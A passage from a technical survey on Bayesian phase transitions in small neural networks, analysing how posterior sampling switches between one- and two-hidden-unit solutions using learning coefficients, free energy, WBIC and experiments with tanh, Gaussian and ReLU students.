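1. Remove every unit whose contribution has a standard deviation below the tolerance, and add its mean to the constant a₀.
2. Where b is negative, flip the signs of all the unit's weights. Sort the units by b and then by c, so that copies that differ only by exchanges or sign flips look the same.
3. Merge units with similar b and c into one unit, and keep the merger if the function changes by less than the tolerance.
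4. Check the merged units against the tolerance again, because duplicates can cancel.

ReLU units need no sign flips, but those that are active on every input all merge into one linear unit.

Take the tanh student

f(x) = 1.2 tanh(0.8x) − 0.8 tanh(−x).

The norms of the two units' weights, (1.2, 0.8) and (−0.8, −1), are 1.44 and 1.28, so any norm threshold up to 1.28 gives a count of two. The products of incoming and outgoing weights are 0.96 and 0.8, so any threshold on them up to 0.8 also gives two. But flipping the second unit's signs turns it into 0.8 tanh(x), which nearly duplicates the first. Adding the outgoing weights and averaging the incoming ones in proportion to them gives the single unit 2 tanh(0.88x), which differs from f(x) by less than 0.01 at every input. With standard normal inputs, the root mean square difference is about 0.005.

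The right count is therefore one at a root mean square tolerance of 0.01. At the same tolerance, the teacher tanh(0.5x) + tanh(1.5x) counts as two units, because the best single-unit fit to it has an error of 0.026. At a tolerance of 0.03, that teacher would also count as one unit, and the experiment could never detect the transition.

The choice of tolerance can create an apparent transition. Random errors in the function shrink roughly like 1/√n, so a fixed tolerance can classify noisy one-unit solutions as two-unit at small n but correctly as one-unit at large n. If the tolerance shrinks with n, an unchanged posterior can appear to gain a unit. Comparing counts at several tolerances, including counts for draws from the prior, reveals both problems.

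### Occupancy and free energy

A phase's occupancy is the fraction of samples in it. If the one-unit and two-unit phases have occupancies p₁ and p₂, the estimated difference between their free energies is F₁ − F₂ = log(p₂/p₁). The precision of this estimate depends on how often the chain crosses between phases, so even ten thousand samples give a poor estimate if the chain crossed only twice.

Thermodynamic integration calculates the free energy of the whole student. The derivative of the flattened posterior's free energy with respect to β is the average of nLₙ at that β, and at β = 0 the free energy is zero. Therefore

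F = ∫ E_β[nLₙ] dβ, with β from 0 to 1.

Exchange Monte Carlo already supplies samples at each β. For β well above 1/n, their average total loss is about nL + λ/β, and integrating this from 1/n to 1 gives nL + λ log n. Half of the logarithmic term comes from β below 1/√n, which is 0.01 at n = 10,000, so evenly spaced values of β would miss most of that half.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, proved that the average of nLₙ at the single value β = 1/log n has the same leading terms as the free energy, even for singular models. This average, called WBIC, also has a random error that grows like √(log n). To estimate λ, Murfet and colleagues measure the average of nLₙ at five values of β, fit a straight line against 1/β, and use its slope as the estimate.

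WBIC can misplace a transition if the sampler covers the student's whole parameter space. At β = 1/log n, the phases have roughly the relative weights they would have with n/log n data points. In the previous section's example, with a loss gap of 0.005 and a difference of 3/4 in λ, the posterior switches at n = 1,040. The samples used to compute WBIC don't switch until n/log n reaches 1,040, at n of about 9,500. At n = 5,000, about 86% of them would still be in the one-unit phase, and WBIC would be too high by about 16. Computing WBIC separately for each phase avoids this error.

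### The variance of the log-likelihood

The quantity β²·Var_β[nLₙ] measures how much the total log-likelihood varies between samples. It is the counterpart of heat capacity in physics, which is why it is called the "Bayes specific heat". Within one phase it is close to λ, apart from the effects of noise in the data, because a gamma distribution with shape λ and scale 1/β has variance λ/β². Murfet and colleagues give an equivalent rule: raising the temperature 1/β by a small amount raises the average of nLₙ by λ times that amount.

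If two phases share the posterior, the difference between their average log-likelihoods adds to the variance of the log-likelihood. At n = 1,040 in the same example, the averages differ by about 4.5. If each phase holds half the posterior, this difference adds 4.5²/4, or about 5, to a within-phase variance between 1.25 and 2. A peak in the variance as n or β changes is a sign of a first-order transition, but a chain that stays in one phase will not show it.

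This variance differs from the one in WAIC, another of Watanabe's criteria, which uses the variance of each data point's log-likelihood separately. WBIC estimates the free energy and WAIC estimates the prediction error, and these two quantities can favour different phases. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) relates the two criteria.

### Estimating a local learning coefficient

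Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned WBIC into a local measurement. Around a chosen local minimum w*, they sample from a density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), with β = 1/log n,

and estimate λ as nβ times the average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*). The γ term keeps the samples near w*. For large networks they sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise. SGLD has no accept-or-reject step, so a poor step size can bias the result or make the chain diverge.

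According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), γ should be weak enough for the samples to cover the minimum but strong enough to exclude its neighbours. A simple case shows how much the choice can matter. If the loss is ½hu² in some direction u, that direction should contribute ½ to λ, but the estimate is

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

With n = 1,000 and h = 0.1, this is 0.47 for γ = 1 and 0.06 for γ = 100. A spare unit's directions are often this flat or flatter, so a strong γ can make a network look more degenerate than it is. The method also requires w* to be a local minimum. At a one-unit solution that is a saddle point, nearby samples can have a lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative.

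The best evidence that estimates of λ are accurate comes from deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi derived the exact values. Lau and colleagues tested about 550 random networks with between roughly a thousand and 100 million weights, and their estimates followed the exact values closely, although some chains diverged. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports less accurate results for linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units. In theory λ is −0.5r² + 100r, but the fitted curve had coefficients of −0.43 and 87, both about 13% too small in magnitude.

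Lakkapragada's estimates were also too low for polynomial regression, a regular model, probably because high powers of x are almost indistinguishable between −1 and 1. Some directions in parameter space are then so flat that 500 data points barely constrain them, and the estimate leaves them out. Lakkapragada's explanation is that different polynomials can agree on a bounded range of inputs, which is incorrect because they cannot agree on a whole interval.

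Estimates of λ are less accurate for small ReLU networks. Murfet and colleagues estimated λ for a student with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 weights, using n = 1,000, noise variance 1 and a normal prior with standard deviation 50. For teachers with three, four and five hidden units, the estimates were 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56. With the five-unit teacher, the only flat directions are the five rescalings, so the exact value should be (21 − 5)/2 = 8, about 14 times the estimate.

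Murfet and colleagues concluded that the loss is not quadratic near the optimum. A simpler explanation is that the samples may have come mostly from the phase in which every hidden unit is dead. In that phase only the output constant needs to match the data, and λ is ½. A prior this wide heavily penalizes working units, and at values of β near 1/log n the data have the weight of only about 145 points. If the samples did come mostly from that phase, the estimates are accurate, but for the wrong phase. Counting the working units in the samples would have shown whether they did.

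Lau and colleagues also tried a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. For n from 100 to 100,000, SGLD agreed with a slower sampler that, unlike SGLD, accepts or rejects its steps. The exact λ of this network is unknown, so the agreement supports SGLD as a sampler but doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate. Small tanh networks would make a better test because exact values of λ, such as 2/3 and 5/4, are available. Murfet and colleagues proposed them as a standard benchmark in 2020, but there seems to be no published comparison for the two-unit student.

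### Telling a transition from an artefact

Several checks can show whether a change in the hidden-unit count belongs to the posterior or to the sampler:

- Start chains in each phase, on the same data. If chains that began at one-unit and two-unit solutions end with different occupancies, the sampler has not converged. One chain per data set, as in *Neural Networks and WAIC*, cannot reveal this.
- In exchange Monte Carlo, record the swap rate for every neighbouring pair of chains, because one low rate can block the whole ladder. Also count how often a set of weights travels from β = 0 to β = 1 and back. Neighbours can swap often within each phase while almost nothing crosses between phases.
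- Repeat the experiment on several data sets, and run each one more than once. Differences between data sets are expected, because noise moves the switch, but differences between runs on the same data come from the sampler.
- Change the width of the prior. In a student with one input and biases, a spare unit with zero outgoing weight has two free weights. Doubling the prior's standard deviation gives them about four times as much room, which raises the one-unit phase's advantage by log 4, or 1.4. With a loss gap of 0.005 and a difference of 1 in λ, the switch should move from about n = 1,460 to about 1,770, ignoring other constants. If it stays put or moves the other way, either the sampler or the account of the phases is wrong.

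## Sampling experiments in which the amount of data grows

No published study appears to have tested the critical sample sizes directly, by sampling the posterior of a tanh or ReLU student with known learning coefficients at increasing n and recording where the two-unit phase overtakes the one-unit phase. Watanabe expects the posterior to jump between regions in practice, because even a huge data set is far from the infinite-data limit of a deep network, and warns that such jumps make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong. Watanabe's argument is theoretical and includes no sampling results. The experimental evidence comes from related networks and from one ordinary student whose results nobody has compared with a calculated λ.

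### An ordinary student at falling temperature

In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Plummer (2026) samples the posterior of a two-layer student network fitted to data from a teacher network. The student has ten hidden units, one input, biases and an output constant. Plummer varies the inverse temperature β instead of n, and runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at values of β spanning several orders of magnitude. Raising β should have much the same effect as adding data.

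To count units, Plummer multiplies the sizes of each unit's outgoing and incoming weights, sᵢ = |aᵢ||bᵢ|, and computes

N = (s₁ + … + s₁₀)² / (s₁² + … + s₁₀²).

N is 10 if all the products are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. As β rises, N falls, and β·Var(N) has a pronounced peak at intermediate β. Plummer concludes that configurations with different numbers of active units coexist near the peak.

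N falls as the amount of data grows, whereas in the theory more data bring more units into use. The two differ because N includes units that the data do not require. At small β the data barely constrain the weights, so the samples resemble draws from the prior, in which most units have sizeable weights. (If all the weights are independent standard normal variables, N is about 5.) A count with a tolerance matched to the noise would ignore most of these units, because at small β their contribution is indistinguishable from zero given the data. The fall in N therefore reflects the loss of units that were active under the prior, and N could miss a later change from one necessary unit to two.

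N can also differ between networks that compute the same function. Two duplicate units with outgoing weights 1 and 1 give N = 2, but changing those weights to 2 and 0 gives N = 1 and leaves the function unchanged. Plummer argues that a count should depend only on the function a network computes, and N does not meet this condition.

The peak is weak evidence of coexisting phases, because the factor β can produce one by itself. Take a regular model with a single weight w, a standard normal prior and excess loss w²/2. Ignoring noise in the data, the posterior at inverse temperature β is normal with variance 1/(1 + βn). The average of w² then falls steadily as β rises, and

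β·Var(w²) = 2β/(1 + βn)²,

which peaks at β = 1/n. This model has only one phase.

A more useful result for small networks is Plummer's identity, which says that the derivative of a quantity's average with respect to β equals the quantity's covariance with the total log-likelihood. If half the samples use one unit and half use two, and the log-likelihoods of the two groups differ by 4.5 on average, as in the earlier example at n = 1,040, the covariance is 4.5/4, or about 1.1. Raising β by 0.1 should then raise the average number of units by about 0.11. A sampler that reproduces the switch but not this derivative has not mixed properly.

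Plummer calls the experiments illustrative. The description of this one does not give the activation function, the sample size, the teacher's width or the β at which the peak occurs, so readers cannot use it to test a calculated transition point.

### Two transitions with Gaussian units

Networks of Gaussian units have given clearer results. Each hidden unit produces a bump with height a, centre μ and sharpness ρ, and the network adds them up:

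f(x) = a₁ exp(−ρ₁(x − μ₁)²/2) + … + aₖ exp(−ρₖ(x − μₖ)²/2).

These networks are close relatives of tanh networks. A bump can have zero height, and two bumps can coincide and act as one.

In *Estimating a minimum required sample size for Bayesian learning*, Tokuda, Nagata and Okada (2015) used a teacher network with two such units and generated 100 data sets, each with 101 points and a noise variance of one millionth. They sampled with exchange Monte Carlo and plotted the results against an effective amount of data, nβ/s², where s² is the noise variance.

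The specific heat of the two-unit student changed abruptly at two places and was roughly constant elsewhere. Before the first change, the data were too weak to determine anything. Between the changes, the student used its two units to represent a single bump, and after the second change it represented both bumps. A one-unit student showed only the first change. The free energies of the two students crossed at the second change, at an effective amount of data of about 10,000. This corresponds to 10,000 data points at a noise variance of 1, or 100 data points at a noise variance of 0.01.

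However, n was 101 throughout. Without tempering, the effective amount of data in this experiment is about 10⁸, so the crossing occurred at β of about 0.0001. Tempering multiplies both the log-likelihood advantage of the two-unit solution and its random variation by β. For a given average advantage, the variation is therefore √β times what it would be in an untempered experiment at the same noise level, or about 1%. This means estimates from the 100 data sets can agree closely at the transition, even though untempered data sets with the same effective amount of data would give considerably different locations for it.

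The later and fuller study, Tokuda, Nagata and Okada (2020), in *Emergent limits of an indirect measurement from phase transitions of inference*, removes the noise in the data altogether. Its main calculations sample from a density proportional to

φ(w)·exp(−(b′/2)·∫(f(x, w) − f*(x))² dx),

where φ is the prior and b′ is the inverse noise variance divided by the spacing between neighbouring inputs. Less noise and denser inputs both raise b′. The prior is exponential with mean 10 for the heights and the sharpnesses, and normal with standard deviation 5 for the centres, so heights cannot be negative. Parallel tempering ran at 400 values of b′, with 100,000 sweeps after the chains had settled.

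The teacher in the main example has two bumps of height 5 and sharpness 10, centred at −0.25 and 0.25. They overlap so much that their sum looks like a single bump.

| Range of b′ | Student width with the lowest free energy | Specific heat of the two-unit student | Posterior of the two-unit student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | Close to the prior |
| Middle | 1 | 1.5 | One bump and a spare unit |
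| High | 2 | 3 | Both bumps, nearly Gaussian |

The specific heat has a peak at each of the two changes. Tokuda and colleagues call the lower one the signal detection limit and the upper one the signal resolution limit. They also generated single noisy data sets of 101 points with the overlapping teacher. Selection by free energy gave one unit at a noise level from the middle range and two at a level from the high range.

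The resolution limit is far above the detection limit because a single bump approximates two bumps well. The best single bump, with a height of 7.55 and a sharpness of 5.54, leaves an integrated squared error of about 0.058, while an output of zero leaves an error of 43. If both changes required the same gain in log-likelihood, the resolution limit would therefore be at a b′ about 740 times as high as the detection limit. The complexity penalty grows with b′, so the actual ratio should be somewhat larger.

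Specific heat matches the learning coefficient only when averaged over data sets, or at high temperature. Tokuda and colleagues show that for noisy data the specific heat converges to a function of b′ if the inverse temperature shrinks at least as fast as 1/log n. For the ordinary posterior, the noise in each data set adds a random amount to the specific heat that does not vanish as n grows. An experiment with one data set at each n would therefore show less clean plateaus than those in the table.

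### The spare unit between the transitions

In the middle range, the two-unit student computes nearly the same function as a single best bump. Tokuda and colleagues list three ways in which it can do so exactly on the observed inputs:

- **Duplicated units.** Both bumps have the same centre and sharpness as the best single bump, and their heights add up to its height.
- **A zero-weight unit.** One bump matches the best single bump and the other has zero height, so its centre and sharpness are free.
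- **An out-of-range unit.** One bump matches and the other is so narrow or so far away that it is zero at every observed input. Its height is then free as well.

The plateau at 1.5 suggests that out-of-range units matter most. With a one-unit teacher, a zero-weight unit leaves four conditions to meet, three for the working bump and one for the spare bump's height, so λ = 2. Duplicate units give the same value. An out-of-range unit leaves only the three conditions for the working bump, so λ = 1.5, the same as for a student with a single unit.

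A Gaussian never reaches zero, but its tail falls so quickly that this makes little difference. A bump as sharp as the teacher's, centred 2 units outside the observed range, is about 500 million (e²⁰) times smaller at the nearest observed input than at its centre. The spare unit can therefore occupy a region of weight space whose volume hardly shrinks as b′ grows. The same is true of dead ReLU units when the inputs are bounded.

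Tanh units don't have this freedom, because a tanh unit with its bend far outside the observed range still outputs a constant, which the output constant has to offset. So the sampled values 1.5 and 3 don't apply to a tanh student, whose calculated coefficients with biases are 5/2 and 7/2. Without biases, and with two teacher units that are close together, the penalty's growth rate rises in steps of only ¼ and ½. These would be much harder to see in sampled specific heat than the step of 1.5 for Gaussian units.

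### Noise and separation

Tokuda and colleagues then moved the teacher's bumps to −δ and δ and repeated the calculation for a range of δ. The resulting phase diagram, with axes b′ and δ, has three regions, in which students with zero, one and two units respectively have the lowest free energy. The closer the bumps, the higher the b′ needed to resolve them. At δ = 0 the two bumps coincide, so one unit can reproduce the teacher exactly and the second transition disappears.

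For small δ, the resolution limit rises very steeply. Moving two equal bumps slightly apart mainly makes their sum wider and lower, and a single bump can match this change with a different height and sharpness. The remaining error is proportional to δ⁴, so the integrated squared error is proportional to δ⁸. Halving δ from 0.25 to 0.125 reduces the integrated squared error from 0.058 to 0.00032, a factor of about 180. For tanh units without biases, halving the distance between the teacher's incoming weights reduces the loss gap by a factor of only about 16, because a tanh unit has no adjustable width to match the first difference.

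The expansion also shows that the student can go from the one-bump solution to the two-bump solution without crossing a barrier. If the student's bumps are at −ε and ε, with their heights and sharpnesses adjusted, the leading part of the integrated error is proportional to (δ⁴ − ε⁴)². This falls as ε grows from 0 to δ, so two duplicates can move apart without the fit ever getting worse. The one-bump phase lasts until high b′ because it occupies far more volume, including all the settings with an out-of-range unit. A peak in the specific heat therefore does not show that a chain would have to cross a region of poor fit.

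When δ is about 1 or more, the two peaks in the specific heat of the two-unit student merge. The bumps are then far apart, and data sufficient to detect them are also sufficient to distinguish them. But comparing the free energies of separate students still favours one unit over a range of b′, where the posterior of the one-unit student is far from Gaussian. Tokuda and colleagues point out that comparing free energies selects between students, whereas the specific heat describes the posterior of one student. The specific heat is therefore more relevant to a switch within a single posterior, and by that criterion a teacher with well-separated units has no intermediate one-unit phase.

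### Polygons in a ReLU autoencoder

Chen and colleagues did vary n and compare the result with calculated learning coefficients. Their network has six inputs and tries to reproduce them at its six outputs through a hidden layer of only two units:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The hidden units are linear, and the ReLU acts at the outputs. In each data point, one randomly chosen input has a value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The matrix W assigns each input a two-dimensional vector, so the solutions can be drawn as polygons. In the 6-gon, all six vectors point to the corners of a regular hexagon. In the standard 5-gon, five vectors form a pentagon and the sixth is zero.

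Both polygons use both hidden units, so the phases differ in how many input features the network represents, not in how many hidden units it uses. The transition to the 6-gon still resembles the hidden-unit problem, because it brings a dead ReLU into use. This is the output ReLU for the missing feature, which is dead because its bias is negative.

Here the learning coefficient λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. W and b contain 18 weights, and rotating the whole polygon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 such directions around the 6-gon and gives λ = 8.5. At the 5-gon, the missing feature's vector and bias can also vary without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives λ = 7. The loss is 0.04819 at the 6-gon and 0.06874 at the 5-gon. A variant of the 5-gon with a positive sixth bias has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.06180. Since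 its λ equals the 6-gon's and its loss is higher, it should never hold the largest share of the posterior under the formula that combines loss and λ.

For each n, Chen and colleagues generated ten data sets and ran six NUTS chains on each from random starting points. After 500 burn-in steps, each chain took 5,000 more, and they kept every tenth, giving 3,000 samples per data set. They classified each sample by how many of its six vectors were corners of their convex hull and by how many biases were positive, then checked the classes by inspecting clusters of similar samples.

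The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700, close to the crossover at n = 601 that the free energy formula gives when the prior is included. The formula gives odds of about six to one in favor of the 5-gon at n = 500 and in favor of the 6-gon at n = 700.

The same experiment with fewer features also agrees with the theory, but is a weaker test of it. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss and should dominate at every n, and it did. With five features, the 5-gon should eventually replace the 4-gon, and in the samples it did. But the predicted n for this switch is uncertain, because the 4-gon lies where several formulas for the loss meet, and Chen and colleagues list values of λ from 4 to 5.5 for it. With their estimate of the constant, these values put the switch between about n = 190 and n = 380.

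### How much the polygon result confirms

The match between 601 and the observed range is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears, because the prediction depends on which loss the sampler used. Chen and colleagues define the likelihood with half the squared error but use the whole squared error in their prediction. If the sampler used the likelihood as written, the loss gap is half as large and the predicted switch moves to about n = 1,320, twice the observed value. If it used the whole squared error, the prediction of 601 stands. The match suggests that the sampler used the whole squared error, but if we infer the loss from the match, we cannot also count the match as independent support for the formula.

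The constant Δc is also uncertain, and an error of 1 in it moves the predicted switch by about 55 data points. The estimate includes only the prior density at the centre of each polygon. It omits the integral over the 6-gon's three extra quadratic directions, which gives a factor of (2π)^(3/2), or about 16, in favour of the 6-gon before accounting for the curvature of the loss. This factor alone would lower Δc by 2.8 and cancel the whole contribution from the prior.

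The data set has an effect in the other direction, because a 5-gon can leave out any of the six features and the posterior favours leaving out one that happens to be rare or small in the data. The effect is visible at n = 1,000, where the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to one in favour of the 6-gon, so only about two of 3,000 samples should be 5-gons. But Chen and colleagues found a distinct minor cluster of 5-gons in one run, and in the example they show, every chain visited less probable phases.

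A rough calculation can account for this. Using the whole squared error, the 6-gon's expected log-likelihood advantage at n = 1,000 is 20.6, but the advantage varies with which feature the 5-gon omits, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. Choosing the best of the six features to omit typically reduces the advantage by about 7. That choice accounts for only a sixth of the 5-gon settings, and with both effects included, the odds for the 6-gon fall to roughly ten to one. The formula leaves out this variation because it uses the expected loss, which is the same for every omitted feature.

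A single transition point also does not determine Δλ and Δc separately. With Δc fixed at 2.75, changing Δλ from 1.5 to 1 or 2 would move the switch to near n = 430 or n = 780, both outside the observed range, but a different Δc could compensate for either change. The experiment is stronger evidence for the switch's existence, direction and rough scale than for the exact learning coefficients.

The range of usable n was narrow. Below 400, the posterior was so spread out that many samples resembled no known polygon, and other variants of the 4-gon became common. At n = 4,000, the chains got stuck. Most of them started near the 5-gon variant with a positive bias, and only one of these reached the 6-gon. The share of 6-gons in the samples therefore depended mainly on how many chains had started near the 6-gon. If these samples were treated as representative of the posterior, they would suggest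 that a phase with the same λ as the 6-gon and a higher loss had become important again at large n.

### Alignment in wide networks

The transitions above occur with a fixed number of weights. Tokuda and colleagues therefore place theirs outside the standard classification into first-order and second-order transitions, which physicists apply to systems whose size goes to infinity. Wide Bayesian networks have transitions that fit this classification.

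*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. The sample size, n, grows like d², so it stays comparable to the number of weights, whereas in the small-network theory the number of weights stays fixed as n grows. Barbier and colleagues use the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, to calculate what happens as n/d² increases.

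With little data, the student learns combinations of the teacher's weights without matching individual teacher units. Above a critical value of n/d², some student units align with particular teacher units, an alignment that Barbier and colleagues call specialisation. Units with the largest outgoing weights specialise first, because they affect the output most. If the outgoing weights are all the same size, nearly all the units specialise together. If the sizes vary continuously, the theory predicts an infinite sequence of transitions.

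The order resembles the one expected in a small network, where the posterior starts to use a unit at a smaller n if that unit lowers the loss more. But in this theory the student has the same width as the teacher, so it has no surplus units to remove, and its outgoing weights can be treated as known. Specialisation changes what the student's units represent without changing how many the function needs.

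Sampling is difficult here as well. In tests with incoming weights restricted to two values, a Metropolis sampler got stuck and never found the specialised solution. With normally distributed weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found it for some targets, but the time needed appeared to grow exponentially with d.

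## Sampling experiments in which the teacher network changes

An experiment can keep the sample size fixed and change the teacher network so that one hidden unit becomes a better or worse substitute for two. Carroll did this with ReLU networks in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, a master's thesis that Daniel Murfet supervised at the University of Melbourne. Unlike the Gaussian units and the autoencoder of the previous section, these are ordinary two-layer networks, and the phases differ in how many hidden units they use.

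### Two weight vectors that rotate together

The student has two inputs, two hidden units, biases and an output constant, which makes nine weights. The teacher is

f*(x) = ReLU(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ − ⅓) + ReLU(−x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ − ⅓).

At θ = 0, the incoming weight vectors of the teacher's two hidden units point in opposite directions. They rotate towards each other as θ increases and coincide at θ = π/2 (about 1.57). The teacher is then 2·ReLU(x₂ − ⅓), which one unit can compute.

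The inputs (x₁, x₂) are uniform on the square [−1, 1]², and every weight has a standard normal prior. For each θ, Carroll sampled the posterior with NUTS in four trials of 20,000 samples and averaged the results.

To remove the effect of rescaling, Carroll multiplied each unit's incoming weight vector by the size of its outgoing weight, then classified samples by the lengths of these effective weight vectors. A sample belongs to the two-unit phase if both lengths are close to 1, and to the one-unit phase if one is close to 0 and the other is close to 2. All remaining samples form a third class.

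The two-unit phase held more of the posterior at small θ, and the one-unit phase overtook it at θ = 1.26, where each of the teacher's weight vectors is still 0.31 radians (18 degrees) from the vertical. Between θ = 1.26 and π/2, the one-unit phase held more of the posterior even though no single unit can reproduce the teacher. The share of unclassified samples rose at intermediate angles, which Carroll attributed to the fixed limits on the lengths. At θ = π/2, the phase with two lengths near 1 had almost no samples.

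### The error of a single unit

The free energy formula can explain the switch only if the best single unit is accurate enough at θ = 1.26. Let ψ = π/2 − θ be the angle between each weight vector and the vertical. The function 2·ReLU(x₂ sin θ − ⅓) differs from the teacher only between the teacher's two activation boundaries, which are now lines in the square. The gap between these lines and the height of the difference are both proportional to ψ, so the mean squared error is proportional to ψ³ and is about ψ³/12 for small ψ.

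At θ = 1.26 the best single unit is approximately

ReLU(1.66x₂ − 0.48) + 0.006,

with a mean squared error of 0.0016. Its effective weight vector has length 1.66, well short of the 2 that defines the one-unit phase. Near the switch, some good one-unit solutions may therefore have landed in the unclassified group, which would help to explain why that group grew.

Dead units cause a similar problem. On this square a unit is dead if its bias is below −(|b₁| + |b₂|), where b₁ and b₂ are its incoming weights, which has a probability of about 0.11 under the standard normal prior. A dead unit can have an effective weight vector of any length, but it is classified as spare only if that length is near zero.

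Carroll also discarded samples with a negative outgoing weight, reasoning that a good sample's outgoing weights must all be positive because the teacher's are. This holds only for working units; a spare unit's outgoing weight can have either sign. If the filter removed every sample with a negative outgoing weight, it removed about half of the one-unit solutions and hardly any of the two-unit ones. All three problems lower the measured share of the one-unit phase, so the true switch may come at a slightly smaller θ.

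### Five parameters against nine

Carroll compared the result with the size bound for ReLU networks, which is half the number of weights in the smallest network that computes the teacher's function. With two inputs, a one-unit network has five weights (two incoming weights, a bias, an outgoing weight and an output constant), and a two-unit network has nine. The bound therefore gives coefficients of 5/2 and 9/2, and the phase with the smaller coefficient dominates the posterior near π/2.

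As with one input, these numbers are too high to be learning coefficients because they include the rescaling direction of each working unit. Without those directions, λ is (9 − 2)/2 = 7/2 for the two-unit phase and (5 − 1)/2 = 2 for a working unit beside a dead one. The second working unit therefore adds 3/2 to λ, compared with an estimate of 2 from the size bound.

Nagayasu and Watanabe proved the bound for the student as a whole, and it also cannot locate a switch by itself. For every θ strictly between 0 and π/2, the smallest exact network has two units and the coefficient is 9/2. Obtaining a switch at 1.26 requires adding the one-unit phase as an alternative with its own loss, then comparing two upper bounds as if they were the free energies.

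The comparison depends on n/s², the sample size divided by the noise variance, because only this ratio enters the expected log-likelihood advantage. The table gives the value of n/s² for which each calculation predicts the switch at θ = 1.26.

| Calculation | n/s² |
|---|---|
| Size bound, difference of 2 in λ | 25,000 |
| Rescaling removed, difference of 3/2 | 18,000 |
| Difference of 3/2, with estimated constants | about 7,000 |

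The constants come from a Gaussian approximation around each solution, which includes the prior density, the curvature of the loss and the probability of a dead unit. They make a large difference because the loss curves only weakly around the two-unit solution. Its two weight vectors are only 36 degrees apart, so small rotations of either vector barely change the function, and the solution occupies more volume than would be expected from its λ alone.

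The angle at which the switch happens is a poor way to measure λ, because the error grows so steeply with ψ that a small change in angle offsets a substantial change in the penalty. At n/s² = 18,000 and with the constants left out, the switch is at 1.26 radians if the difference in λ is 3/2 and at 1.22 if it is 2. Uncertain constants and imperfect phase limits can easily hide a shift of 0.04 radians.

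Carroll did not attempt such a measurement because estimating free energies and learning coefficients by sampling was too difficult. The thesis instead draws its conclusions from plots of the posterior and the frequency of each phase. The experiment supports the predicted direction of the switch and shows that the one-unit phase is more probable for a range of teachers that need two units, but it cannot distinguish between 7/2 and 9/2.

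### Is the change abrupt?

Carroll classifies the switch as first-order because one region overtakes another, but no loss barrier separates the two regions. A spare unit can become a duplicate of the single best unit, with each producing half of the original output, without changing the function, just as a spare tanh unit can. As the two weight vectors then rotate apart, each small rotation fills in part of the missing strip between the teacher's activation boundaries, and the error falls until the student matches the teacher.

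Volume separates the phases. Most one-unit solutions have a spare unit whose weights can vary widely, and few of these solutions lie near the start of this route. The free energies of the two regions can still cross, but the posterior may have mass between them.

The larger unclassified share at intermediate angles could come from this connecting region, from the shorter weight vector of the best single unit, or from ordinary posterior spread. A histogram of the shorter effective length at each θ would help test for a first-order switch. Two separate peaks, one growing as the other shrinks, would support such a switch, and a single peak that moves towards zero would not.

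### When one unit is enough

At θ = π/2 the student can reproduce the teacher either with one unit or with two duplicate units whose effective weight vectors add up to (0, 2). Both kinds of solution have an effective hidden-unit count of one, so the near absence of samples with two lengths around 1 reflects which degenerate solution the posterior uses, not a difference in the number of units needed.

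The size bound gives the two arrangements the same coefficient because it depends only on the function, but their local learning coefficients differ. With a dead spare unit, λ = 2. Duplicate units must satisfy the same four conditions and also keep their activation boundaries close together. This extra requirement added 1/3 to λ with one input. With two inputs, it adds 2/3 because one boundary can be tilted or shifted relative to the other, so λ = 8/3.

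Ignoring constants, the ratio of posterior mass near duplicates to mass near dead units then falls like n^(−2/3), which is a factor of about 370 at n/s² = 7,000. Carroll's limits reduce the count further because they include only duplicates that share the slope almost equally, which excludes a split such as 0.5 and 1.5. The calculation therefore predicts the scarcity of duplicates, provided that dead units are included.

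### The prior and the chains

Carroll objects that the experiment's normal prior, centred at zero, gives small weights higher density and so might favour switching a unit off. At θ = π/2 it does not, because the highest prior density is the same for a single unit with slope 2 as for two duplicates whose slopes add up to 2. If a unit's incoming weights and bias have combined length v and its outgoing weight has size a, then v² + a² is at least 2va. Rescaling the unit reaches this minimum, which depends only on the unit's function. Added over the units, the minimum sum of squares is the same in both cases.

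At θ = 1.26, the best single unit has a slightly smaller minimum than the teacher's pair, which makes its highest prior density about 1.5 times as high. The larger advantage comes from the volume that a spare unit can occupy, and a flatter prior does not remove it. A dead unit stays dead if all its incoming weights and its bias grow in proportion, so the prior probability that a unit is dead remains 0.11 however wide the prior is. A working unit has to match particular values, which become less probable as the prior widens.

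Doubling the prior's standard deviation should therefore favour the one-unit phase by a further factor of almost 4. With n/s² near 7,000, the switch would move from 1.26 to roughly 1.23. Carroll tried flatter priors and found that the preference for the degenerate phase remained. This result agrees with the calculation but does not show that the prior is irrelevant.

The runs with flatter priors are also less trustworthy. Their chains could become very unstable and produce samples with very high loss, a sign that they had not converged, and Carroll did not go on to tune them. The activation function may be partly responsible. Dinh, Ho and Nguyen (2024), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient*, analysed the leapfrog method, which follows the sampler's path in short steps. For a smooth network, the error in one step is proportional to the cube of the step size, but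 the corners of ReLU introduce an error proportional to the step size itself. This larger error makes the sampler reject more proposals, which Dinh and colleagues confirmed in simulations and on a real data set.

Rejecting proposals preserves the sampler's target distribution, so this inefficiency does not by itself bias a long chain. But it makes the results of four trials less reliable, because an average over trials may not show that each chain stayed in one phase.

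### A control with the number of units fixed

In Carroll's other experiment, the student and the teacher both have three hidden units. The teacher is

f*(x) = ReLU(u₁·x − ⅓) + ReLU(ϑu₂·x − ⅓) + ReLU(u₃·x − ⅓),

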